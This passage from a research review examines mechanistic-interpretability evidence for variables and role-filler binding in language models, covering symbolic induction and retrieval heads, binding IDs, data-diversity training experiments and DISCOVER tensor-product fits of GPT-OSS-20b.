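2. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads predict the next variable. They operate at the final "^", where the model has to produce its answer. They attend to the third items of the two complete examples, both marked A, and pass on A as the prediction.
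3. In the later layers, retrieval heads replace the variable with its value. The query now represents A and matches the key of "ks", which fills the A role in the third example. The value is the token "ks" itself.

The symbol abstraction heads do roughly what the Abstractor's designers built into it by hand. The retrieval heads perform indirection by using a variable to fetch a token stored at another position. Yang and colleagues found that the heads' average attention patterns largely fitted this account.

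### Telling a variable from a token

At the end of the first example, "iac" is both a particular token and an instance of A, so activity at that position could represent either. Yang and colleagues separated the two with pairs of prompts:

| Prompt | First example | Second example | Third example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (ABA) | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| Different rule (ABB) | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |
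| Same rule, last two tokens exchanged (ABA) | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ixe ks | ixe |

To test for variables, the researchers ran the model on the ABB prompt, recorded the activity of one head, and copied it into the same place while the model processed the original prompt. This causal intervention is called patching. The two prompts have the same answer, and each of their complete examples ends in the same token, so copying activity that represents only a token should change nothing. If the activity represents a variable, copying it turns an A into a B, and the model should answer "ixe", the B of the original prompt.

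The last prompt in the table provides the opposite test. It follows the same rule as the original, so copying a variable from it should have no effect, but copying the answer token should change "ks" to "ixe".

To measure the effect, Yang and colleagues used logits, the raw scores that a model assigns to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. If L is a logit before patching and L′ is the same logit afterwards, the patching score is

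s = [L′(ixe) − L′(ks)] − [L(ixe) − L(ks)]

Suppose "ks" has a logit of 12 and "ixe" has 7, and patching changes them to 9 and 10. The score is (10 − 9) − (7 − 12) = 6. A score of zero means that patching did not move the model towards the predicted answer.

Copying variables had an effect in the early layers at the third item of each example and in the middle layers at the final "^". Copying tokens had its effect in later layers, also at the final "^". The three-stage account predicts this order. A fairly small number of heads produced the effects.

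Yang and colleagues then disabled heads, starting with the highest-scoring ones. For each of the three types, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead disabled the lowest-scoring heads in the same layers, or heads chosen at random, they had to disable almost all of the model's 5,000 or so heads to have the same effect. So the model needs these heads for the task, though they may have other functions.

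Yang and colleagues also looked for the circuit in 12 other models. Every model they tested from the Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 families had all three types of head and solved the task almost perfectly when given ten examples. The older and smaller GPT-2 models did poorly, and the researchers found no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads in them.

### Traces of the token in the variable

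If a head's output represented only a variable, it would be the same for every A, whatever the token. Yang and colleagues measured how similar the outputs were for many pairs of prompts. They then correlated these similarities with those expected if the output depended only on the variable, and with those expected if it depended only on the token.

| Type of head | Correlation with the variable pattern | Correlation with the token pattern |
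|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| Symbolic induction | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Retrieval | 0.11 | 0.35 |

The outputs of the symbol abstraction heads mostly reflect the variable, but they also depend partly on the token's identity. The vector for A is somewhat different when A is "iac" than when it is "ptest". Yang and colleagues also saw traces of the token in the symbolic induction heads, although the correlation there is close to zero. In the first version of their paper, they concluded that these heads do not represent "perfectly abstract variables" and that the model probably only approximates the three-stage procedure, as a limitivist would expect.

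The leak need not matter if later stages do not use it. Yang and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell A from B using the heads' outputs, and tested it on prompts made from entirely different tokens. Its accuracy was above 98 per cent for both symbol abstraction and symbolic induction heads. Part of each output therefore represents the variable in the same way for all tokens.

But the classifier shows only that this information is available, not that the model uses it and nothing else. The paired prompts cannot show this either, because by design they keep the third token of each example the same. The outputs of the symbolic induction heads fitted the variable pattern less well on prompts the model got wrong (0.49) than on prompts it got right (0.63). This suggests that less abstract codes are associated with worse reasoning, but not that the leaked tokens cause the errors.

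A more direct test is to patch between prompts that have no tokens in common. Wessel reports in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* that patches at the induction stage still work in this case. Wessel also patched activity between prompts with different numbers of examples, which raised accuracy from 17 to 88 per cent on prompts with one example, and from 1 to 56 per cent on prompts with none, which contain no information about the rule. These results are good evidence that the signal from the symbolic induction heads works largely independently of the tokens that produced it.

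### Whether the signal is a variable or a rule

The symbolic induction heads are named after induction heads, which researchers had already found in many transformers. An ordinary induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came next. After "Harry Potter" has appeared once, for example, it helps the model continue "Harry" with "Potter". The two types are mostly different heads. Yang and colleagues scored each head for ordinary induction, based on its attention in a repeated sequence of random tokens, and the correlation with its score for symbolic induction was only 0.11.

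The symbolic induction heads overlap far more with the heads that produce function vectors. A function vector is a pattern of activity that represents a task the model has inferred from examples, such as giving the opposite of a word. Adding the vector to a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task. The correlation between the two groups of heads was 0.86, and Yang and colleagues conclude that they are essentially the same heads.

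With only two rules, the next variable is A exactly when the rule is ABA. On a simpler interpretation, the heads might therefore signal that the rule is ABA rather than that the next variable is A. This signal would be just as independent of the tokens, but it would label a whole pattern, whereas a variable in a classical system is a constituent that can appear in many different patterns.

In a further experiment with four-item patterns (AABA, ABCB and ABCC), Yang and colleagues found some evidence of finer structure. The keys and queries of the symbolic induction heads mainly represented an item's position within its example. A head that tracks positions can handle more complicated patterns than one that tracks only the preceding variable. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, another version of Wessel's paper, also supports the division into stages. Adding function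 vectors to prompts without examples raised accuracy to as much as 86 per cent, but this depended critically on an intact retrieval stage, so a separate operation turns the signal into a token, whatever the signal represents.

Yang and colleagues also looked for the circuit in two tasks that involve relations other than sameness. In one, the model had to complete letter strings, such as changing "w x y" to "w x z" after seeing "i j k" become "i j l". In the other, it had to give synonyms or antonyms. All three stages appeared in both tasks, but not always in the same heads. For symbolic induction heads, the scores for synonyms and antonyms were correlated at −0.63, so heads that mattered for one relation tended not to matter for the other.

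This resembles the rule about "married to" from the start of the report, which applied to any people but depended on the relation. The model seems to have a common layout for applying relations to arbitrary items, but which heads apply a relation depends partly on the relation. This specialisation counts against the idea of one operation that handles every relation, but not against symbols, since a classical machine could also have separate programs for synonyms and antonyms.

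### Binding IDs

The retrieval heads can return "ks" only if the model has recorded that "ks" is the A of the third example. Yang and colleagues assume that it does this with something like binding IDs, which *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) reported in two earlier families of language models.

In one of Feng and Steinhardt's prompts, Alice's home is the French capital and Bob's is the Thai capital, and the model has to name the city where Bob lives. They proposed that the model gives both members of a pair the same label, or binding ID, and answers by finding the country whose label matches Bob's. The labels are vectors that the model adds to the vectors for the people and countries:

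```
Alice   + person label 0        France     + country label 0
Bob     + person label 1        Thailand   + country label 1
```

Simple addition could not bind fillers to roles in Smolensky's problem, but it works here because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token. Alice's label and Bob's label are never added together, so they don't get mixed up.

To test the proposal, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the two labels by averaging over many prompts, then used this difference to swap the labels inside the model. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answers.

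| Labels exchanged | First person (%) | Second person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Countries only | 0 | 3 |
| People only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 97 | 99 |

Either exchange alone reversed the answers, and the two together cancelled out, as expected if the model only checks whether labels match. Adding random vectors of the same size had almost no effect.

The labels are also fairly independent of the subject matter. Feng and Steinhardt inserted labels from other tasks into prompts about three people and three countries. Accuracy was 88 per cent with labels from the original task, 71 per cent with labels from a task about coloured shapes, and 47 per cent with labels from a task about biographies, compared with 33 per cent for guessing.

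Binding IDs resemble symbols but are not discrete. A mixture of two binding IDs often works as a new one, and the model confuses IDs that are too close together. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different method to bind items, instead of binding IDs.

### Longer lists and chains of variables

Two or three pairs are an easy test of binding. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested nine models of 2 to 72 billion weights on longer lists, and found three ways of retrieving an item. One of their examples shows how they told them apart. The model processes "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", and has to say what Tim loves. At the last token, the researchers insert activity from another prompt, in which Ann is second in the list and loves pie, and the question is what Ann loves. The answer then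 depends on what the inserted activity represents:

- If it represents a position, the model should answer "jam", because Joe is second in the original list.
- If it represents the name in the question, the model should answer "ale", because Ann loves ale in the original list.
- If it is a direct pointer to the word "pie", the model should answer "pie".

The models used all three methods. In lists of 20 groups, position controlled the answer near the beginning and end, but accounted for only about 20 per cent of the behaviour in the middle, where the positional signal often spread to neighbouring groups. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a mathematical model that combines the three methods. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to one language model's actual probabilities. A version using only position scored 0.44, lower than a model that treats every answer as equally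 likely.

An operation that retrieves items by name can be just as general as one that doesn't. A program that looks up "Ann" in a table also compares names, and it treats them all alike. The blurring of positions departs more clearly from a symbol system, because a program would look up items in the middle of a list as reliably as items at the end.

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) studied variables in the programmer's sense. They trained a transformer on 17-line programs in which it had to follow chains of up to four assignments and ignore irrelevant ones. A shorter program might contain the lines "b = 8", "q = b" and "z = q", and the transformer would have to find the value of z, which is 8.

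The network first learned to answer with a digit, and was right about 12 per cent of the time. It then learned that the answer was often on one of the first two lines, which raised its accuracy to 56 per cent. Eventually it learned to follow the chain, which raised its accuracy above 99.9 per cent. By then, names and digits occupied separate parts of its activity. Swapping only the part for names changed the answer as predicted in 87 per cent of cases, and swapping only the part for digits did so in 92 per cent.

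But the network never stopped using its shortcut for the first line. It often used the shortcut when the answer was on that line, and used the general method only when necessary. A nearly perfect score therefore did not mean that the network always used the general method. The programs also used the same 26 letters and ten digits in training and testing, so the experiment does not show whether the network could handle a new variable name.

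Other work suggests caution about how researchers identify these mechanisms. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) reports that a model's vectors for each variable in a program form a tight cluster, whatever the surrounding code. But it plots only the 30 dimensions that best predicted which variable was which, so some clustering would be expected.

*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) tested three models, each with about a billion total or active weights, on prompts about who lives in which city. It selected the heads that attended most strongly to the correct city and disabled them. In one model, disabling five such heads changed accuracy by less than a percentage point, even after the study excluded heads that mainly attend to the start of the text. Disabling heads that attend to the preceding token reduced accuracy by 37.6 points. These heads normally supply information to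 ordinary induction heads, and *Assign and Add* (2026) notes that variable binding often relies on an induction circuit.

Yang and colleagues selected their heads by patching rather than by attention, so this criticism does not apply to their main result. The criticism does suggest that a model can solve simple binding problems with less specialised mechanisms. For example, a model may be able to find the value of x by locating the last "x =" and copying what follows.

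### Training data and architecture

None of the work on pretrained models explains why variables emerge in them. Li and Webb investigated this in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) by training networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns, with one complete example in each prompt. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) had already reported that even a two-layer model can learn such abstract templates.

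Li and Webb's transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two types. Instead, they kept the two tokens of the incomplete example in separate parts of their activity, one for each role. They then used a rotation that depended on the rule to move the correct token into the part from which they read the answer. The matrix S, which exchanged agent and patient in Smolensky's code, works similarly.

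Li and Webb measured how strongly a network relies on abstract roles with a quantity they call the flip rate. They averaged the activity at the third token over 1,000 ABA prompts and over 1,000 ABB prompts. Then, for a new ABA prompt, they changed the activity z at that token, in every layer, to

z − (ABA average) + (ABB average)

and did the reverse for ABB prompts. The flip rate is the proportion of prompts for which the network then gives exactly the answer that the other rule requires. For "ks ixe ks ptest yi", the normal answer is "ptest", and a flip would change it to "yi". Since the averages come from other tokens, a high flip rate means that the network has a representation of the role, or of the rule, that works for tokens in general.

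The flip rate depended heavily on how varied the training data were:

| What Li and Webb varied | Less varied data | Flip rate (%) | More varied data | Flip rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary size | 50 tokens | 0 | 500 tokens or more | close to 100 |
| Number of rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5 | 10 | 95 |
| Training examples | 200 | near 0 | 100,000 or more | 100 |
| Tokens restricted to one role | all | near 0 | none | 98 |

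The result for training examples is the least surprising, because networks trained on very few examples also failed the ordinary test. The last row, on role-token bias, is more informative. Li and Webb use this term for the proportion of tokens restricted to one role. If "ks" is always an A and "ixe" is always a B, the network can identify the rule from the third token alone, without comparing it with the other two. As the bias rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the flip rate fell from 98 per cent to near zero, although accuracy on ordinary new prompts stayed close to perfect.

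Li and Webb then reversed the roles, so tokens that had always been As became Bs. Their appendix indicates that they also used reversed prompts to measure the flip rate in the bias experiments, a harder test than the one used for the ordinary accuracy scores. Networks trained with 100 tokens and complete bias failed on the reversed prompts. Networks with much larger vocabularies succeeded at every level of bias, so they could handle tokens in roles that those tokens had never filled in training. This comes close to strong systematicity on Hadley's scale, though in a language with only two patterns.

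Architecture made much less difference. Li and Webb removed features of the transformer that might encourage symbolic processing, and trained each version with 10,000 tokens. The flip rate was still 100 per cent when each position had its own weights in the layers between attention steps, and when queries, keys and values all came from the same matrix. It was about 90 per cent when a small network replaced the dot product that compares queries with keys. A plain multilayer perceptron, which has no attention, reached 100 per cent in all five runs, but took about twice as many training steps as the transformer to master the task.

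The figure for the perceptron is harder to interpret. Li and Webb could edit a transformer's activity at a single token, but a perceptron has no separate activity for each token, so they had to edit the whole hidden layer. That change could have acted directly on a later stage of the computation. They acknowledge they do not know how the perceptron implements the rule.

Li and Webb conclude that data diversity, not architecture, is the main cause of symbolic mechanisms. Yang and colleagues' tests of GPT-2 provide some independent support. The smallest pretrained GPT-2 model showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads, but Li and Webb's transformers, which had the same basic design, developed them after training on suitable data. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) also finds that training on images can shift a model from binding by position, which is brittle, to matching content wherever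 it appears.

But the size of the network also matters. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, Li and Webb's standard network learned the task while its flip rate was still zero, and the flip rate rose only after about 6.5 times as much training. A network with two layers and about half a million weights had a flip rate of 96 per cent when it first mastered the task. Li and Webb suggest that it was too small to learn the statistical shortcut. Networks of different sizes can therefore learn different solutions from the same data, at least for a time.

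Li and Webb repeated some of the tests with prompts that paired arbitrary entities and attributes, as in Feng and Steinhardt's work. Role-token bias again lowered the flip rate, but only from 100 to 44 per cent, and both a transformer and a perceptron reached 100 per cent on unbiased data. The tasks are still very small. Li and Webb suspect that the two missing types of head require a greater variety of rules, and they leave open how their findings apply to large models trained on mixed data.

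Fodor and Pylyshyn complained that one could just as easily wire a network to be unsystematic as systematic. In the bias experiments, Li and Webb produced both kinds of network from one design by changing the training data. An explanation of why a network treats all fillers alike would therefore have to mention its training data as well as its design. Ordinary text probably falls between the extremes they tested, since names appear in many roles but some words appear mostly in one. If so, a language model's operations may be more independent of content for some words than for others.

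## Role-filler structure in the vectors of trained networks

An attention head can fetch a filler by its role only if the vectors it reads record which filler has which role. Smolensky's tensor product code, designed in 1990, records this by multiplying each filler vector by its role vector and adding the results. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues investigated whether networks learn such a code without being designed to use it. Their method, DISCOVER, fits a tensor product model to a network's vectors, replaces the real vectors with the fitted ones, and checks whether the network still behaves correctly.

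McCoy, Tal Linzen, Ewan Dunbar and Smolensky introduced the method in *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations* (2018) and used it on recurrent networks. The 2026 work extends it to transformers, including large language models.

### Replacing a network's vectors

The simplest example is a recurrent network that reverses lists of up to six letters, turning Q M Z into Z M Q. An encoder compresses the list into a vector of 64 numbers, and a decoder writes the reversed list using only that vector. McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies, all of which reversed every new list correctly. The 64 numbers must therefore encode which letters were in the list and where, but inspecting them does not reveal how.

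DISCOVER works as follows:

1. The experimenter chooses a set of roles, such as "first", "second" and "third".
2. A model gives each letter a filler vector f and each position a role vector r. It encodes a list as W(f₁⊗r₁ + … + fₙ⊗rₙ) + b, where the matrix W and the vector b stretch, rotate and shift the result to match the network's 64 numbers.
3. Training adjusts the letter vectors, the role vectors, W and b until the model's output for each list is as close as possible to the encoder's. The network's own weights stay fixed.
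4. The experimenter gives the decoder the model's vectors for new lists and counts how often it writes the whole reversed list correctly.

The decoder was never trained on the model's vectors, so it can succeed only if they resemble the real ones in the properties the decoder uses.

Step 1 allows many choices. McCoy and colleagues compared five role schemes, shown here for the list Q M Z C:

| Role scheme | Q | M | Z | C |
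|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
| Right to left | 4th from last | 3rd from last | 2nd from last | last |
| Bidirectional | 1st and 4th from last | 2nd and 3rd from last | 3rd and 2nd from last | 4th and last |
| Neighbours | between start and M | between Q and Z | between M and C | between Z and end |
| No positions | present | present | present | present |

With bidirectional roles, the decoder got at least 99.98 per cent of lists right in each of the ten networks. Right-to-left roles worked nearly as well, but left-to-right roles worked poorly, presumably because positions counted from the end are more useful for reversing lists. The scheme without positions also worked poorly, because it cannot distinguish Q M Z from Z M Q.

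Success was not guaranteed, because a tensor product model can produce only certain patterns of vectors. Write Q₁ for what Q contributes when it comes first, M₂ for what M contributes when it comes second, and so on. With left-to-right roles,

(Q₁ + M₂ + Z₃ + b) − (Q₁ + S₂ + b) + (V₁ + S₂ + b) = V₁ + M₂ + Z₃ + b

so the vectors for Q M Z, Q S and V S completely determine the vector for V M Z. Nothing forces a recurrent network to obey this equation. There are more than 320 million possible lists, and the bidirectional model has to build a vector for each of them from b and the contributions of just 546 pairs of a letter and a role. Extra roles don't guarantee a good fit either. The neighbours scheme has 729 roles, compared with 21 for the bidirectional scheme, and did worse.

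### Small networks and language models

McCoy and colleagues repeated the experiment with four kinds of network and three tasks: copying a list, reversing it, and alternating letters from its start and end. One kind was a transformer whose decoder could read only one of the encoder's vectors, so that vector had to hold the whole list. Bidirectional roles gave an average accuracy above 99 per cent in 11 of the 12 combinations of network and task, and 97.3 per cent in the twelfth.

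They also trained networks to put the letters in alphabetical order, which makes the original order irrelevant. The scheme without positions now worked reasonably well. No scheme worked very well for the standard transformer on this task; the best reached 87.1 per cent. The method can therefore show that a scheme fits a network poorly, and the structure it finds depends on what the network had to learn.

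A language model has a separate vector for every token at every layer, so it is less obvious which vectors to replace. McCoy and colleagues began with the full stop, because earlier research suggested that its vector summarises the preceding sentence. They trained a separate decoder to reconstruct a sentence or list from the full stop's vector, then gave that decoder the fitted vectors instead. They did this for seven language models.

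For simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet", the roles *subject*, *verb* and *object* gave perfect accuracy. For lists of nouns, bidirectional roles did about as well as the real vectors. Bidirectional roles also did much better than grammatical roles on more complicated sentences, even when the decoder's task was to produce a grammatical analysis. The vector at the full stop seems to store mainly word order. But these results come from decoders trained for the experiment, so they don't show that the language models themselves use this structure.

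To test that, McCoy and colleagues analysed GPT-OSS-20b, a language model from OpenAI with publicly available weights, and had it produce the answers itself. It had six tasks:

- **Arithmetic:** working out expressions such as 7 + −6 × 3.
- **Logic:** choosing the conclusion that follows from two premises, such as "No polite agents are painters" and "All gamblers are painters".
- **Code:** predicting the output of a short Python program that defines two functions and two lists, then applies one of the functions to one of the lists.
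- **Language:** putting a sentence into the passive, putting it into the present tense, or turning it into a question (three separate tasks).

They replaced the vectors for the part of the prompt that varied, at every token and every layer. In the most successful scheme, each token's vector also contained all the earlier tokens. For example, in "The spy helped the poet", the vector at "helped" would contain "the", "spy" and "helped", each in a role that combines its own grammatical position with that of "helped". Schemes in which each vector contained only its own token did worse.

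With the best scheme, GPT-OSS was almost as accurate as with its own vectors. The largest drop was 2.36 percentage points, in arithmetic. This is impressive because a single formula for each layer replaced all the computation that normally produces those vectors. But the scores measure only whether answers were correct, so a similar score on the logic task, where GPT-OSS normally got 76 per cent right, does not show that it made the same mistakes.

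A fit can also preserve behaviour while missing much of what a vector contains. In *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, Zhang and McCoy (2026) applied the same kind of model to simple sentences and measured how much of the variation in the vectors it explained. It explained over 90 per cent for embedding models, which are built to summarise a text in one vector, but the figure for the three language models was given only as at least 60 per cent. The unexplained variation may be irrelevant to who did what to whom, or it may be something that a role-filler description leaves out.

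Similar structure appears in a network that plays the board game Othello. Earlier work had found a direction in its vectors for each combination of a square and a colour. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026), Andrew Lee, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg built those directions from one set of vectors for squares, another for colours, and a matrix that binds the two.

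### Changing one filler or one role

If a vector is a sum of role-filler pairs, an experimenter should be able to exchange one pair and leave the rest alone. To change the list Q M Z to Q M U, McCoy and colleagues took the network's own vector, subtracted the fitted contribution of Z in third place, and added that of U in third place:

vector for Q M Z − Z₃ + U₃ ≈ vector for Q M U

The edit may change every number in the vector, because no particular entries belong to the third letter. In the small networks, edits like this produced the intended output almost every time.

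Editing GPT-OSS was more complicated because its later tokens also carry information about earlier ones. For example, when the prompt contained −2 + 3 × −4, which equals −14, McCoy and colleagues changed the 3 to an 8 in all the vectors that should contain it. If the edit works, the model should answer −34. Edits of this kind succeeded 97.8 per cent of the time.

Other edits kept the filler and changed its role. In "The economists stopped the polite tourists", the researchers subtracted "polite" as an adjective describing the object and added it as an adjective describing the subject. If GPT-OSS is converting the sentence to the present tense, it should write "The polite economists stop the tourists". Such edits worked 98.0 per cent of the time for adjectives, 89.2 per cent for prepositional phrases, and 95.8 per cent for relative clauses such as "who surprised the gardener". Across 31 kinds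 of edit to fillers and roles, with 100 examples of each, the average accuracy was 90.3 per cent.

Perhaps the role edits merely change a word's numerical position. To find out, McCoy and colleagues compared pairs of edits like these:

```
The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian.
→ The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian.

The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian.
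→ The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian.
```

Both edits move "popular" from fifth place to eighth, but the grammatical change differs. If only numerical position mattered, each edit should also work on the other sentence. In 12 of 16 such tests, the mismatched edit worked at most 7 per cent of the time, while the matching edits always worked at least 94 per cent of the time. In the other four tests, all with relative clauses, the mismatched edit worked between 38 and 61 per cent of the time. GPT-OSS therefore depends heavily on grammatical structure in these tasks, but the edits don't always separate grammatical structure from word order.

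Zhang and McCoy used their fits to predict the results of patching. In three language models, they replaced the copied activity with activity they built by swapping one role-filler pair. The effects across layers and tokens were almost identical to those of ordinary patching, with correlations above 0.999.

These edits bear on Fodor and McLaughlin's objection that the constituents of a tensor product are imaginary and so cannot cause anything. Changing the contribution that the fitted model attributes to "polite" usually has the same effect on the output as moving the word in the prompt, even though the vector contains no separate token of "polite".

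### Pairs left out of the fit

Neither a good fit nor a successful edit shows that a network combines roles and fillers freely. A network could have an unrelated vector for each role-filler pair, one for *cats-as-subject* and another for *cats-as-object*, and add up the vectors for the pairs in a sentence. These vectors would be like the atomic features that Fodor and Pylyshyn thought could not explain systematicity. DISCOVER could still fit such a network, because the matrix W can assign an arbitrary vector to each pair if the filler and role vectors are long enough.

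McCoy and colleagues therefore left some pairs out when they fitted the model. For example, they never included a list with C in third place. The network itself had trained on such lists, so it had a vector for them, which the model had to predict. Suppose the network's codes were

```
                First place         Third place
A               (1, 2, 0, 0)        (0, 0, 1, 2)
C               (3, 1, 0, 0)              ?
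```

If the network combines letters and positions systematically, the missing code should be (0, 0, 3, 1). If it has an unrelated vector for each pair, the missing code could be anything, such as (7, −2, 0, 5), and we could not predict it from the other three codes.

A model might get some answers right by elimination. Suppose a network copies the list A M C D Q W, and the fit left out the pairs A in first place, C in third and D in fourth. A model that knows nothing about these pairs could at best place M, Q and W correctly and guess the order of the other three letters. There are 3! = 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders, so it would be right one time in six. The baseline is 1/n! for n unfamiliar pairs.

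DISCOVER clearly beat this baseline in nearly every case. The exceptions were one transformer trained on letters, some of the language models' first layers, and GPT-OSS on arithmetic. McCoy and colleagues also tested two artificial networks whose encodings they knew, one using tensor products and the other a separate random vector for each role-filler pair. DISCOVER fitted both well when trained on all the pairs, but it could predict missing pairs only in the tensor-product network. Because DISCOVER can closely fit even a network without systematic structure, its success at predicting missing pairs in the trained networks is the best evidence in the study that their roles combine with fillers systematically.

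The results depend on a penalty that encourages the fitted model to use fewer dimensions. In three language models, accuracy on examples with five missing pairs was zero without the penalty and between 86 and 90 per cent with it, against a baseline of less than 1 per cent. The penalty did not create the pattern that the researchers were looking for, because it acts only on the fitted model and could not make that model predict the vectors of a network that lacked the pattern. The failure without the penalty suggests that the fitted model can fit familiar pairs well without finding the pattern.

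Arithmetic is a more serious exception. On problems with two missing pairs, accuracy was 43 per cent with the best penalty, below the baseline of 50 per cent. Guessing should score above 50 per cent here, because swapping the two factors in a product doesn't change the answer. The low accuracy may be because the model had only a handful of digits to learn from in each position, or because GPT-OSS had already begun the calculation. If a vector contains −12, the result of 3 × −4, that part of it is not the sum of one contribution from 3 and another from −4. McCoy and colleagues note that a failure could also be due to noise. The test provides no evidence of free combination in arithmetic, even though the edits to numbers worked well.

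### What the experimenter supplies

The experimenter has to tell DISCOVER which roles to look for. McCoy and colleagues chose this approach because they wanted to study how networks encode information when it is fairly clear what they need to encode. An earlier version of the method learned its own roles, which might help with ordinary text, where nobody knows all the roles in advance. The prompts in this study were much more uniform. Every arithmetic problem, for instance, had three numbers, one multiplication and one addition.

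A role scheme that fits well may also contain more information than the network uses. Bidirectional roles would perfectly fit a network that only counted positions from the left, because the fitted model could ignore the position from the right. A good fit also doesn't show that the network uses tensor products in particular, since DISCOVER can fit the related vector codes too. McCoy and colleagues conclude only that the network binds fillers to roles by some kind of multiplication and then adds the results.

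DISCOVER describes how a network stores information, but not how it computes with that information. McCoy and colleagues compare themselves to a biologist who describes a complete feather without explaining how feathers grow. They don't claim that GPT-OSS calculates a tensor product. The edits show that its later processing responds to roles and fillers, but they don't show which operations it performs on them. Attention-head circuits like those found in other models may perform these operations, but those circuits were found in different tasks.

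A classical architecture needs both constituents and structure-sensitive operations. DISCOVER provides evidence of something like constituents, though they are spread across the vector. Its evidence about operations is less direct.

### Compositional codes without compositional generalisation

If networks store roles and fillers in this way, their frequent failures on new combinations are puzzling. McCoy and colleagues cite an experiment by Najoung Kim and Linzen, in which networks learned to translate sentences into representations of their meaning. If "hedgehog" had appeared only as a subject in training, the networks often made mistakes when it was an object. A tensor product code with a vector for "hedgehog" and another for *object* should be able to represent the new combination.

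McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network may develop compositional codes only for combinations it has met. They illustrate this with word2vec, a program from 2013 that learns a vector for each word from the text around it. Its vectors approximately satisfy

king − man + woman ≈ queen

Later researchers questioned some of these results, but the example works as long as such results are possible. Word2vec is a lookup table in which each word has its own row, and training adjusts that row when the word appears. If "queen" never appeared in the training text, its row would keep its random starting numbers and the equation would fail. The other vectors would still have a compositional structure, but the program would have no operation that used this structure to work out the vector for "queen".

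The test with missing pairs does not rule this out, because McCoy and colleagues hid the pairs from DISCOVER but not from the network. They showed that DISCOVER can predict the network's vector for C in third place after the network has learned from lists with C in third place. The test does not show whether the network would have produced that vector without such training.

A network can also fail even when its codes for new combinations are perfect. Liang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents*, gave networks two coordinates, x and y, in separate units, and trained them to draw a bright spot at that point in an image. The training examples included every value of x and every value of y, but left out all the points in a central square. For points in that square, the networks typically drew several spots, blending training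 images that had a similar x or a similar y. Later layers had mixed the coordinates that the input kept separate. The networks could combine the coordinates correctly when Liang and colleagues used design changes or special training examples to make them translate each coordinate separately into the space of the image.

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, explain part of the problem mathematically. They studied models with a fixed compositional code in which only the final weights learn. For an input with components a and b, such a model's output has the form

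f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a, b)

The last term lets the model learn any answer for a pair in the training data. That term is missing for a new pair, so the model can only add a value for *a* to a value for *b*.

This is enough for tasks such as adding hidden numbers, but not for judging whether two items belong to the same group. Suppose A and B belong to one group and D and E to another, and the model has to give a positive output for "same" and a negative one for "different". For four new pairs, it would need

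```
f₁(A) + f₂(B) > 0        f₁(D) + f₂(E) > 0
f₁(A) + f₂(E) < 0        f₁(D) + f₂(B) < 0
```

Adding the two inequalities in the first row shows that f₁(A) + f₁(D) + f₂(B) + f₂(E) is positive, but adding the two in the second row shows that the same sum is negative. So the model cannot get all four right, however good its code is.

Lippl and Stachenfeld found that such a model can fail in two ways even on tasks it could solve. It may rely partly on memorised pairs, which contribute nothing when the pair is new, or on a shortcut that happened to work in training. They confirmed their predictions for these tasks in several kinds of deep network. Their proof does not apply to every network, since one that also changes its internal codes during training, as language models do, may not be subject to the restriction.

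A compositional code can still help greatly when the later operation is simple. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) proves that if a code is a sum of separate contributions, such as one for shape and one for colour, two combinations for each value are enough to train a linear classifier that handles all the others. It also finds that being able to read a feature from a vector does not guarantee such generalization, because the contributions may not add up in the same way for new combinations.

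DISCOVER's results are therefore compatible with the failures on SCAN and similar tests. A systematic network must be able to encode combinations that were absent from its training, and its later operations must treat those codes like familiar ones.

### Whether the symbols are only approximate

McCoy and colleagues take their results as support for limitivism, the view that networks approach symbol systems without exactly realising them. Editing the roles and fillers in GPT-OSS changes its behaviour predictably, which counts against the eliminativist's expectation that theories of the mind will do without symbols. But the edits work only 90.3 per cent of the time on average, whereas the implementationalist expects an exact symbol system.

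The separate decoder had trained only on the language model's real vectors. It reconstructed complex sentences correctly 71 per cent of the time from GPT-OSS's middle-layer vectors at the full stop, and 96 per cent of the time from DISCOVER's vectors. McCoy and colleagues infer that the real vectors contain an imperfect version of the role-filler structure, and that the decoder learns to rely on this structure and so does better with a clean version.

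That interpretation is reasonable, but DISCOVER has an advantage because it builds its vector from the sentence itself, with every word in its correct role. GPT-OSS may have lost some of the words by the time it reaches the full stop. The improvement shows that the decoder reads role-filler structure, but it does not show whether the real vectors are worse because their symbols are inexact or because some of the information is missing.

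An implementationalist could say much the same about the failed edits. The figure of 0.903 depends on both the network and the fitted model, so an edit could fail even in a network with exact symbols if the experimenter chose slightly wrong roles or the fit was poor. Some failures might also be random noise. This defence would be stronger if someone found roles that raised the figure close to 1. Without such roles, exact symbols remain a hypothesis. Even perfect edits would not show that the network follows a symbolic program step by step.

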